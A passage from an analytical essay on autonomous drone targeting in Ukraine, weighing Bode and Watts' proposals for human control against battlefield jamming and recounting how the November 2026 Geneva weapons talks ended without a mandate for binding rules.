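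In Bondar's figures, the large gain in successful strikes came from drones that can navigate and finish an attack without a link to the pilot, and a person can still choose the target for those. This suggests that necessity is a strong argument for automating the last stretch of flight, but a much weaker one for letting the drone choose the target, unless jamming is so heavy that the pilot loses the video feed before any target comes into view. That may happen in places far behind the front, such as Crimea. But nobody has published figures showing how much more a drone achieves when it also selects the target.

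The last objection is that someone who sets the area and the type of target is still in control. Marton observes that parts of the front contain only military targets to a depth of 40 or 50 kilometres, though he adds that civilians always remain in built-up areas, even after months of siege. Bode and Watts accept part of this objection, because it describes what they call the situational dimension of control. But they reply that this form of control is not enough for loitering munitions. The anti-personnel models they studied can stay in the air for 15 minutes to six hours and have a range of five to 50 kilometres, so the precise target is unclear at launch.

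This reply works against a munition that roams for hours, but less well against Kokhanovskyy's quadcopters, which flew a few kilometres to a defined area. New Scientist's source said that these drones were to destroy anything in the area, but the law protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Bondar quotes a captured Russian who saw no Ukrainian soldiers until he gave himself up, "only drones". Limiting the area does not protect a soldier who surrenders inside it. Someone watching the video can notice that his hands are up, but if nobody is watching, the software has to.

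### The recommendations and the Geneva talks

Bode and Watts want a binding treaty that would require a person to assess each target in real time and would limit how long, how far and in what surroundings these weapons may operate. It would also ban autonomous targeting of people and the use of machine learning in targeting functions. They also want operators to understand how the software works and where it fails, and states to publish more about how they train them.

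Some of these rules would put Ukraine at a serious disadvantage. Bode and Watts suggest that weapons might deactivate or destroy themselves when the link to the operator breaks. If every drone did this, Ukraine would lose most of the improvement that Bondar reports, because jamming would again end the attack. Ukraine could far more easily accept their alternative, which is to prevent only strikes on people that an operator has not authorised. The ban on machine learning is harder to reconcile with how the war is fought. Read literally, it would cover software that helps a pilot pick out a camouflaged tank, even when the pilot makes the decision. Bode and Watts object that such algorithms are unpredictable, but that is a much better reason to keep them from making the final choice than to forbid them as an aid to it.

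Armies can improve training and design without waiting for a treaty. AutoPractices, the follow-on project to AutoNorms, took this approach in its 2025 map of practices, which starts from what people working with military AI can do themselves.

States had a chance to begin work on a treaty in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the agreement under which the Geneva talks take place. Halfway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the 128 member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules.

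Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Under a much weaker draft at about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, states would still "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. States agreed to elaborate an instrument by consensus, without settling its contents or whether it will be binding. Løvold supports a treaty and blames both countries, but by his account Russia refused the word "negotiate" at the end.

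The outcome is poor evidence that states in general now accept a smaller human role, since most of those in the room wanted binding rules. But it leaves armies free to set the standard by what they do, as Bode and Watts feared in 2023. Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules must now pursue them outside the convention. Before the conference, *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, by Alexander Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argued that states have options other than a treaty, such as political declarations and guidance on existing law, which can also influence what they do. These would be easier to agree on, but Ukraine supports UN resolutions on the human role and, if its former defence minister is right, has still tested drones that choose their own targets.
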